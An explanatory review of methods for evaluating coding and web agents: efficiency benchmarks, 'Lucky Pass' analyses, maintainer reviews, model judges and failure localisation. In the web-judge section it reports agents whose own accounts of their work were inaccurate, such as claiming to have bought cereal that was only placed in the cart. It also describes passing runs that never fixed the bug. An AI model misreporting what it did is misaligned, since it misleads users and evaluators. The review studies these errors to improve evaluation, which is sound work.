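*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of SWE-agent on a Django task. Both pass with nearly the same patch. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent takes nine steps to find the file, edit it once and submit the patch without running anything. With Devstral, it takes 15 steps, which include writing a test that reproduces the bug and running it after the edits.

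The longer run has an efficiency of 9/15, or 0.6, relative to the shorter one. This ratio penalizes all the extra steps equally. Some are wasted, because the agent repeats a failed edit, but others perform a check that the shorter run skipped.

When the baseline is the shortest passing run, collecting more runs makes it more likely that the baseline skipped verification. Suppose that 10% of passing runs skip verification and that these are always the shortest. The chance that the baseline comes from an unverified run is 41% with five passing runs and 88% with 20. If the hidden tests are weak, the unverified patch may also be wrong.

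### A minimum found by exhaustive search

A coding agent can take too many different actions for anyone to prove that a run is as short as possible. The benchmark *DetourBench* (November 2026) restricts its tasks so that a program can find the shortest run.

Each of its 25 tasks is a network of records and actions from a field such as software, medicine or banking. The agent starts with a few records, and opening one may reveal others or a credential that unlocks them. It can open any record it has discovered without going back through earlier ones. Some actions have prerequisites. In a freight task, the agent must open ten particular records before it can review three plans, and then it must commit to the right one.

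A program finds L, the minimum number of accesses needed to reach the goal, by searching the whole network. It tries all sequences of one access, then two, and so on, until one reaches the goal. L ranges from 9 to 20 across the tasks. *DetourBench* calls a successful agent's efficiency attainment and calculates it as L / C, where C is the number of accesses the agent made, including invalid and repeated ones.

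Five models attempted each task three times, for 375 episodes in all. The agent failed if it used up its budget, which was one and a half times the minimum, rounded up.

| Model | Successes out of 75 | Success rate | Average attainment | Invalid or repeated accesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72 | 96.0% | 0.890 | 2.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 92.0% | 0.861 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46 | 61.3% | 0.803 | 2.3% |
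| Qwen3.6-plus | 45 | 60.0% | 0.806 | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 58.7% | 0.836 | 3.4% |

The last two columns cover successful episodes only. GLM-5.2 succeeded least often, but its successful episodes were more efficient than those of DeepSeek and Qwen. That order also holds on the 13 tasks that every model solved, so it doesn't come only from GLM solving different tasks.

Because of the budget, the success rate partly measures efficiency. Of the 99 failures, 95 ran out of accesses, typically with three still to go. A larger budget would probably have turned some of these into inefficient successes, raising the success rate and lowering the average attainment. Under the actual budget, no successful episode could score below about 0.64.

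The same search can measure how close a failed episode came to success. If the agent still needs at least R accesses to succeed, its progress is 1 − R / L and its excess is (C + R − L) / L. In the freight task, where L is 20, a pass-or-fail score gives the same result to six episodes that failed in different ways. Two stopped voluntarily one access short of success, with progress of 0.95. Three ran out of budget when they still needed one to three accesses, and one committed to a wrong plan, after which it could no longer succeed.

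#### Equal success at different cost

On eight tasks, every model succeeded in all three attempts, yet the gap between the most and least efficient model ranged from 0.074 to 0.190. This was three to nine times the variation between attempts by the same model.

The gap was widest on a task that required checking a software project's indirect dependencies against a policy. The minimum was 15 accesses, while Claude Opus 5 used 17.0 on average and GLM-5.2 used 21.7. Neither made any invalid or repeated accesses, so an evaluator who only looked for repetition would find no waste in either. GLM-5.2's extra accesses were to unrelated dependencies, rejected fixes and release information.

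These results don't show how often equally successful models differ in efficiency, because when selecting the first 20 tasks, the developers excluded any task that every model solved unless the differences in efficiency were clearly larger than the variation between attempts.

#### When necessary exploration counts as excess

The search program can't skip required evidence, because the developers made that evidence a prerequisite. But unlike the agent, it has full information about the network, so it always opens the right record first when several look alike.

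Suppose a task takes at least 15 accesses, and at three points the agent must choose among three records that it can tell apart only by opening them. Even the best possible agent would open an average of one wrong record at each point. It would average 18 accesses and an attainment of about 0.84, close to the scores in the table. An attainment of 0.84 could therefore come from needless detours or from searching that the task requires.

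A separate experiment shows how much the agent's information matters. In 40 problems, the agent can find the relevant provisions with a tool called a point-in-time view. Each problem has two versions, one with a sentence naming the view and one without that sentence. The view is available in both, and the shortest route is the same. Across 960 episodes with four models, removing the sentence lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points. Where a model succeeded with both versions, removing the sentence lowered average attainment from 0.763 to 0.637.

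*DetourBench* acknowledges that it measures excess relative to hindsight, and that this excess doesn't show that any particular access was unreasonable. To separate waste from necessary exploration, an evaluator would need to know how well an ideal agent could do with only the information available at each step.

The minimum is also exact only for the network as written. If the developers make an irrelevant record a prerequisite, the shortest route must include it. They tested only four of the 25 tasks to see whether changing the content of the evidence changes the right decision.

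### The five kinds of Lucky Pass

AgentLens scored 1,136 passing runs against its merged references and classified 229 as Ideal, 785 as Solid and 122 (10.7%) as Lucky Passes. It then sorted the Lucky Passes into five categories using fixed rules.

| Category | Runs | Average steps | Average wasted steps | Runs without verification | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 19 | 34,000 |
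| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 | 17 | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 18 | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 | 1 | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 233,000 |

A minimal run has at most eight steps and no checks. In brute-force convergence, the agent tries one thing after another until something passes. An incomplete implementation matches little of the reference and supposedly fixes only part of the problem. In excessive exploration, the agent keeps exploring without a clear purpose. A divergent run reaches a valid fix by a route that the reference doesn't include.

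The waste is concentrated in the brute-force runs. Of the 122 runs, 75 were minimal, incomplete or divergent, and these wasted about one step or less on average.

#### Ideal runs contain more waste

Sahoo and colleagues describe Ideal runs as low in waste, but their own counts contradict this.

| Kind of waste | Ideal runs affected | Lucky runs affected | Steps wasted per affected Ideal run | Steps wasted per affected Lucky run |
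|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 47.6% | 18.0% | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Blind retries | 44.5% | 39.3% | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| Redundant steps | 57.2% | 24.6% | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.6% | 0.8% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cyclic patterns | 41.5% | 15.6% | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Every kind of waste is more common in the Ideal runs. Multiplying each kind's share by the steps it wastes and adding the results gives about 13.5 wasted steps per Ideal run and 7.4 per Lucky run. The per-category averages also give 7.4 for the Lucky runs, so the method seems sound.

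Longer runs have more chances to waste steps, and Sahoo and colleagues say that Ideal runs are longer and more thorough. The Ideal runs may therefore waste a smaller share of their steps, but the paper doesn't give their average length. Blind retries are the clearest sign of waste in the Lucky runs, where they use up about four times as much effort as in the Ideal runs.

The detector also misses waste, because it doesn't count steps that appear in the reference. This rule avoids penalizing useful habits, such as rereading a file after editing it, but it also exempts any useless step from the runs merged into the reference. In one Django task, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix and ran the tests successfully at step 43. It then explored for another 57 steps, often listing the same directories, and used 2.62 million tokens in total. Yet the detector found only 16 wasted steps across all five excessive-exploration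 runs, an average of 3.2 per run. The reference for this task has 621 steps, so many of the directory listings probably matched something in it.

#### Other reasons for the label

Sahoo and colleagues report missing verification in 94.3% of the Lucky Passes, but in their table only 57 of the 122 runs (47%) had no verification step. The larger figure may include runs with less verification than the reference.

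Leaving out the 15 divergent runs, which are valid alternatives, lowers the Lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.

The 41 incomplete implementations are harder to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues say that Lucky Passes produce correct patches, but they also describe these 41 as partial fixes that pass because the tests are weak. Both can be true only if "correct" just means "passes the tests". They call the fixes partial because the runs cover an average of 16.7% of the reference, but a correct fix that takes an unusual approach could also have low coverage. They didn't run stronger tests on the patches, so some of the 41 may be wrong accepts and others valid alternatives.

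That leaves 47 brute-force or excessive-exploration runs (4.1% of all passes) that AgentLens labelled Lucky because of wasted or aimless effort. Another 19 runs (1.7%) skipped verification but wasted no effort.

#### Token costs

Sahoo and colleagues estimate that the 122 Lucky Passes used about 58.3 million tokens, and that 93% of this was excess. (Their category averages add up to only 53.6 million.) Their baseline is a minimal run, which uses about 34,000 tokens. But none of the minimal runs verified anything, so all tokens used for testing count as excess. Using the shortest passing run as the baseline has the same flaw.

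A better comparison is between runs that did similar work. A brute-force run used about five times as many tokens as an incomplete one, and more than half of the runs in each group included some verification. So the difference in token use is real, even if the total excess is overstated.

#### Ranking the models

All eight models change places if their passing runs are ranked by process score instead of by pass rate.

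| Model | Lucky share | Pass rate (place) | Process score of passing runs (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1st) | 66.2 (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2nd) | 67.4 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3rd) | 56.7 (6th) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4th) | 56.1 (7th) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5th) | 54.7 (8th) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6th) | 58.3 (5th) |
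| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7th) | 59.2 (4th) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8th) | 63.4 (3rd) |

Much of this reordering is weak evidence that the models differ in quality. Ranks four to eight span only 4.5 points, and leaving one model's own runs out of the references changed its average by 3.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 has a high Lucky share partly because it produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, which skipped verification but wasted no steps.

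The ranking also favours models that give up easily, because it averages only over passing runs. An untidy pass on a difficult attempt lowers a persistent model's average, while a model that fails the same attempt has it left out. Sahoo and colleagues found the same order on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, so GPT-4o didn't rank third just because it solved easier tasks. But it may still have passed only on its tidier attempts at those tasks. When Sahoo and colleagues included failed runs in the average, GPT-4o dropped to fourth.

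### Five passing runs on one task

The task psf__requests-1724 accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes, more than any other task. It comes from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests, and the relevant code converts the name of the request method, such as "post", to upper case. Sahoo and colleagues compare five passing runs.

| Model | Score | Steps | Share of the reference covered | What the agent did |
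|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 11 | 80% | Fixed the line, added a test, ran tests and reviewed its changes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 | 28 | 64% | Solved the task after exploring more than necessary |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 4 | 12% | Made a targeted edit and stopped without checking it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 32 | 6 | 12% | Wrote a script to reproduce the bug but did not edit the library |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 34 | 16% | Read and searched repeatedly, with no edit |

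With the shortest run as the baseline, GPT-4o's careful fix would have an efficiency of 4/11, or 0.36. GPT-5.3-Codex's run would score 4/6, or 0.67, although it didn't fix anything.

The process score ranks the GPT-4o run first, but the unverified edit gets 33 points and the run without an edit gets 32, so the score barely distinguishes a possible fix from no fix.

If two agents never edited the library, it is unclear how they passed. The hidden tests may sometimes pass on the original code, or AgentLens may have missed an edit, perhaps one made with a terminal command. A missed edit is less likely for GPT-5.3-Codex, because Sahoo and colleagues go through its short run action by action and say it didn't edit the source file.

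#### The tests depend on a web service

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training agents on long tasks, lists psf__requests-1724 among nine SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests need network access. Agents solved all nine in runs with a connection, but the tests timed out in every run without one. Some of these tests send files or login details to httpbin.org, a public website for testing web requests. A copy of the Requests test file, *test requests*, also uses that site unless the tester specifies another server.

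The verdict on a patch can depend on whether an outside service responds. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 34 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass a patch on one run and fail the same patch on another.

An unreliable service could also explain how unmodified code might pass. If the service was down when SWE-bench's developers tested the original code and up when they tested the fix, a test unrelated to the bug would count as fail-to-pass. That test would then pass on the original code whenever the service worked.

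Nobody has shown that this happened here. *Arctic-SWE* names only one task, django-7530, as already passing before any edit. But if its check ran offline, it couldn't have caught psf__requests-1724, because that task's tests time out without a connection, whatever the code does. An evaluator could settle the question by grading an empty submission several times with the service working.

The evidence so far shows that the tests depend on the network, but not that the original code passes them. If the account of the GPT-5.3-Codex run is accurate, its pass is a wrong accept, because a script that reproduces a bug doesn't fix it. The label "Lucky Pass" would then be misleading, since it implies that a poor process led to a correct result.

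### Measuring a run without a reference run

An evaluator can also describe a run's structure without comparing the run to another. Liu and colleagues do this with Graphectory, which turns a run into a graph. Each distinct action is a node, and arrows show the order of the steps. If the agent repeats an action, an arrow returns to the same node. Other arrows record how the agent moves between folders, files and sections of code.

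Graphectory also sorts the actions into localization (L), patching (P) and validation (V). The 15-step Django run described earlier becomes L₅P₅LPV, which means five localization actions, five patching actions and then one of each kind. The shorter, nine-step run becomes L₆P, which has no V because the agent never validated its patch. The evaluator can judge this using only the general plan that SWE-agent gives its models, which is to find the problem, fix it and test the fix.

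Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs by two agent programs and four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs generally had larger graphs and more repetition than successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, because it gathered more context and tested repeatedly even when it succeeded. A large graph can therefore be a sign of being stuck in one model and of thoroughness in another. Liu and colleagues say these measures alone can't separate useful from useless effort.

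The leap-year runs show why counting repeated actions isn't enough to measure wasted effort. The wasteful run repeats the date tests three times, twice without changing anything and once after correcting the edit. The unusual run repeats its comparison script once, after replacing the function's body. Two of these four repetitions are useful, and an evaluator can identify them by checking whether the code changed in between.

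Liu and colleagues looked for wasteful patterns by flagging suspicious sequences automatically and then examining a 15% sample by hand. They found nine, such as viewing overlapping parts of the same file, undoing a successful edit or replacing text with identical text. In one run, the agent repeated failing edits to the same file 183 times until it reached its cost limit. None of the flagged sequences in the agents' validation stage turned out to be wasteful, which is a good reason not to automatically count repeated tests as waste.

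The size of a graph also depends on the program that runs the model. According to *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), runs with the model Devstral average about 73 nodes in OpenHands and 24 in SWE-agent. Comparing models by graph size is therefore fair only if the models run in the same program.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues monitored agents while they worked and sent them a warning when a suspicious pattern appeared. The warnings raised success rates on problematic tasks by 6.9% to 23.5%, depending on the model, and shortened the runs. This suggests that the warnings identify real problems, but the monitor also stopped agents from submitting unvalidated patches, so some of the improvement may come from additional testing rather than less waste.

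## Model judges and human reviewers compared with tests

A person who reads a patch can notice a fault that no test checks, or accept a correct patch that a strict test rejects. A language model can do the same job, and researchers call such a model a judge. But either may misread the patch or hold it to standards that aren't part of the task.

### Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers reviewed agents' patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. Two of the four maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265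 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed.

The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. They couldn't use their projects' automated checks on the old code, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to object to missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

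To measure how often maintainers disagree with past merge decisions, METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

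METR's error margins for the adjusted figure leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 human fixes. The true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The human fixes had also been reviewed and revised before their projects merged them, while the agents had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems.

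Acceptance also seemed to rise 9.6 points per year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading model of each period is counted.

### Faults in function and faults in style

Only some of these rejections suggest that the tests were wrong to pass the patch. A pass was wrong if the patch doesn't fix the problem or breaks other code, but not if the patch is merely wordy or ignores the project's conventions, because the tests only check whether the code works. METR's "roughly half" is therefore not an estimate of how often tests pass incorrect patches.

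The maintainers found patches that failed to do what the issue asked and patches with quality problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

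The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. Counting every passing patch rated above 80% as a success reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the rejected patches were nearly ready. The others needed more work, but maintainers could also give low ratings to code that worked but was badly written.

Even when a reviewer rejects a patch for not working correctly, the rejection is an expert's opinion, because nobody ran an example to confirm the fault. TestJack's reviewing model has an easier task, since it only judges tests that a patch has already failed.

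The 31 failing patches came from 27 tasks, and maintainers would have merged a patch that the tests rejected in only one of these tasks. This suggests that strict tests are rare in these three projects, but with so few tasks the true share could be as high as 19%. METR's count also includes only patches good enough to merge. If maintainers turn down many working patches for their style, they will also turn down some correct patches that a strict test rejected, and the count misses those.

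### FrontierCode

The benchmark FrontierCode grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each.

For every task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and decides which are "blockers", faults that would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The grader checks them in several ways:

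- Ordinary tests check the patch's behaviour and whether it breaks existing features.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Limits on the files and lines changed keep the patch to its purpose.
- A language model judges qualities such as readability against a written criterion.
- If correct solutions can differ in names or wording, a language model adapts the tests to the patch before running them.

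Adapting the tests should prevent many correct patches from being rejected, but the model could loosen a test so much that a wrong patch passes, as happened with some of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests. To check for both errors, each author writes a deliberately wrong solution meant to pass the tests and a valid solution that differs from the reference.

Some blockers concern code that already works. In one task, the agent must add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line of a longer warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the same output. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` would affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably object, but a test that accepted the patch for its behaviour would not be wrong.

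#### Version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on October 27, 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. An acceptable patch can still lose points for smaller faults, so these scores aren't the share of patches that a maintainer would merge.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged. Reviewers often found unusual cases that the merged code handled badly, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one project's code. Some of the differences may have other causes, but it is risky for a benchmark to treat a merged fix as correct.

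Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements that the agent should infer from the instructions and existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

A test in Moto similarly required paginating the lists of organizational units as well as accounts, and Zhang and colleagues classed it as strict. A FrontierCode author might instead fault the agent for not being thorough. The maintainers' expertise makes their decision better informed, but they still have to decide what the task requires.

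Cognition's evidence that its grading is more accurate is hard to assess. Lu and colleagues give 81% both as the reduction in wrong accepts compared with SWE-bench Pro and as the reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't check either claim on the tasks, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

### Experts, rules and model judges on web tasks

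*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares rules and model judges with human verdicts on runs by agents that use websites. It covers 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks. Six experts judged whether the runs had succeeded. When a second expert labelled one agent's runs on the benchmark WebArena, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them.

The benchmarks' own rules usually check for a particular answer, page or state. The model judges read the agent's actions and reasoning, and some record of what was on the screen. Precision is the share of accepted runs that the experts considered successful, and recall is the share of successful runs that the evaluator accepted.

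| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Wrong accepts per 100 successful runs | Wrong rejects per 100 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 11 | 44 |
| Most precise model judge (GPT-4o) | 69.8% | 83.1% | 36 | 17 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. The rules and the judge make about the same number of errors, but the rules' errors are mostly good runs rejected, while the judge's are mostly bad runs accepted. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision.

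The rules often marked a correct answer wrong when its wording differed from the expected answer. For example, one task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the park's name, so an agent that answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park would be marked wrong.

The judges often believed what the agent wrote about its own work. On one task, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge agreed. On another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

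Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. The table shows the success rates of two agents according to each evaluator.

| Benchmark | Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| WorkArena++ | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| WorkArena++ | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8% | 11.5% | 14.9% |
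| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 17.4% | 47.8% |
| VisualWebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7% | 17.4% | 34.8% |

The experts put GPT-4o ahead of Qwen on all three benchmarks. On the first two, Qwen scored higher under both the rules and the judge, even though the judge was itself GPT-4o. Replacing the rules with this judge would therefore have corrected the order only on VisualWebArena, where the two agents tied under the rules.

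### Newer judges

These judges used models that are now old. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested an existing judge with a newer model. They also built the Universal Verifier, a judge that turns the task into a list of criteria before seeing the run, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. They compared the judges' verdicts with human labels, made at Microsoft for 140 runs and by outside annotators for 106.

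| Judge and model | Failed runs accepted: Microsoft / outside | Successful runs rejected: Microsoft / outside |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

With the newer model, the existing judges accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier accepts even fewer failed runs, only 1%, but still rejects almost a third of the successful ones. The 1% rate would probably be higher on other runs, because Rosset and colleagues used the Microsoft runs to develop the verifier. The outside set is a fairer test, but its figures imply only about 17 successful runs.

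A judge with an error rate of 8% can still be wrong about many of the runs it accepts. On the outside set, failures were about five times as common as successes, so only about 61% of the runs the Universal Verifier accepted had succeeded. Using it to select training runs there would yield almost as many bad runs per good one as using a judge with a much higher error rate on a set where most runs succeed.

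Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. After the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes they had missed, or the judge may have persuaded them. Rosset and colleagues also disputed 8 of 30 success labels given by the experts in *AgentRewardBench*. In OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit, human engineers found more broken tasks than AI-assisted reviewers did.

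#### Looking for evidence beyond the run

A judge can avoid relying on the agent's account by inspecting the files and databases the agent left behind. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that can inspect these and never counts the agent's own claim as proof. On OSWorld it accepted 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a judge that only assessed the recorded run. But it couldn't reach a verdict on 22% of the runs, and the comparison counts these as rejections. The experiment treated the benchmark's own checks as correct, so it can't show whether the judge corrects their mistakes.

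Two studies compared coded checks with human judgments. In *OpenComputer* (2026), coded checks agreed with human annotators on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95 (79%). The checks could read the exact state of the program, whereas the judge saw only a small part of the terminal's output. In *SCALECUA* (2026), however, coded checks agreed with experts on only 82.5% of 160 runs, close to the model judge's rate in *OpenComputer*. How well a coded check works depends on whether it examines the right evidence.

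Judges can also be far too harsh. *PROBE* (2026) had a model look for policy violations in 207 cases that two people had also labelled. The model reported a violation in 77% of the cases, while the people did so in 20%. It found 38 of the 42 real violations but also raised 121 false alarms. Evaluators therefore can't assume that judges are always lenient when correcting for their errors.

*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites evidence that evaluators that run code and those that only read it work best together. It also cites a study in which a judge was right only 55.4% of the time about patches written to hide security flaws.

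### Showing the judge the reference solution

A judge that sees the reference solution can compare the agent's patch with the developers' fix, so it may notice something missing from the patch. But it may also require the patch to match the developers' incidental choices, as a strict test does.

A model judge may rely heavily on a reference solution even when it is false. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had five models mark physics answers. Every model marked less accurately when given a false solution as the reference. In the most extreme cases, all five gave zero to a fully correct answer because it disagreed with the reference.

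An incomplete reference can also be misleading. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers to factual questions that people judged correct but the reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges that saw relevant facts instead gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, judging by the references was too strict on 66 and too lenient on 5. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

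Judges don't always follow the reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and prepared candidate answers to match each version. The judges often relied on their own knowledge instead, and common changes to their instructions didn't fix this. The study counts this as a failure because the judges were supposed to follow the reference. But ignoring a false reference would help an evaluator who wants to know whether an answer is true.

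The results may differ because a model can recall a simple fact but finds it harder to check a physics solution on its own. If so, references would influence judges more on difficult work such as large patches. But these experiments used exam answers and factual questions, so they don't measure how often a judge would reject a correct patch for differing from the developers' fix.

An evaluator can warn a model judge that a correct patch may differ from the reference. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), this warning goes to a separate model that reviews the grading and sees the reference patch, which the judges never see. Its instructions also require a patch to satisfy the intent of the developers' tests, so the reviewer could still enforce a requirement that appears only in those tests.

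A list of criteria can replace the reference patch, but it brings similar problems. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge with such a list rejected 219 of 504 patches (43.5%) that had passed tests reproducing the bug. Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing its cause, and others broke requirements such as following the language's usual idioms. Some rejections were wrong because the judge made a mistake or the list contained errors. Only some of the 219 rejections therefore show that the tests accepted a patch that didn't fix the bug.

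### Finding where a run went wrong

Developers also use judges to find the step where a run failed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked such verdicts by restarting the agent from points within its own run.

They rebuild the project as it was after step t, then let the agent continue from there many times with its remaining step budget. The official tests grade each result, and the share of successes estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success from that point. The loss at step t is

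V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the losses add up to that success rate. In one Matplotlib run, the agent turned to the wrong class at step 6. Nine of the 32 continuations from just before that step succeeded, and none of the 32 from just after it did.

The agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B and attempted 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times each. Shen and colleagues selected failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times, because a restart can show little on a task where the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails. They measured 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations each.

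Four OpenAI models then tried to name the first mistake in each run. Of their 162 answers that named a step, 107 (66%) picked one where the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all, and only seven picked the one where it fell most. The task is hard partly because many runs have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent lost its chance gradually.

#### Mistakes in successful runs

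The judges also received ten successful runs without being told the outcome. Two other annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 and one person with a software background, read the same ten runs and 30 of the failed ones.

| Reader | Successful runs with a reported mistake | Failed runs with no reported mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 47 |
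| o3 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 30 |
| Human annotator | 1 of 10 | 7 of 30 |

The GPT-6 models reported a mistake in almost every run, whether it succeeded or failed. They also reported one in all ten successful runs by a second, weaker agent. The readers who reported fewer mistakes in successful runs also found none in many failed runs.

A successful run can contain a real mistake that the agent later corrects, such as the syntax error in the wasteful leap-year run. Shen and colleagues call reports of mistakes in successful runs over-flagging, but they didn't restart the agent from points within those runs, so they can't tell whether the reported steps had reduced its chance of success.

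Using these reports to decide when to restart an agent still does harm, because a restart may throw away a run that would have succeeded. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting where a judge placed its label would lower the success rate on these tasks from 44% by 3 to 8 percentage points, while restarting at the points their measurements favoured would raise it to 57%. They also restarted the agent 240 times at those points, and it succeeded in 39% of the new runs, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

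#### The restarts still depend on the tests

Restarting an agent shows where it lost its chance of passing the hidden tests, which may not be where it lost its chance of solving the task. If a test requires an error message that the task never states, V can fall when the agent chooses different wording, even though its patch is correct. V can also stay high after the agent decides to ignore a requirement, if the tests don't check it.

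Choosing only tasks that the agent sometimes solves excludes those whose tests reject all its patches, but a task with a strict test can remain if the agent occasionally guesses what the test requires. A judge that reports no mistake in a failed run on such a task may be right.

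## Effects on scores, rankings and training

A pass rate counts the correct runs that pass together with the incorrect runs that pass. Let t be the share of an agent's runs that are correct, a the share of its incorrect runs that the evaluation accepts, and b the share of its correct runs that the evaluation rejects. The observed pass rate is

t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

The table applies this formula to two invented agents.

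| Agent | True rate (t) | Wrong work accepted (a) | Correct work rejected (b) | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 10% | 25% | 49% |
| Stronger | 70% | 10% | 25% | 55.5% |
| Weaker, with more wrong work accepted | 60% | 30% | 25% | 57% |

In the first two rows, both scores are too low, and a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.5. The formula is equivalent to a + t(1 − a − b), so each point of real improvement adds only 1 − a − b points to the score, which is 0.65 here. If both agents have the same a and b, and the two add up to less than 1, the stronger agent still scores higher, apart from chance variation. The order reverses in the third row because the tests accept more of the weaker agent's incorrect work.

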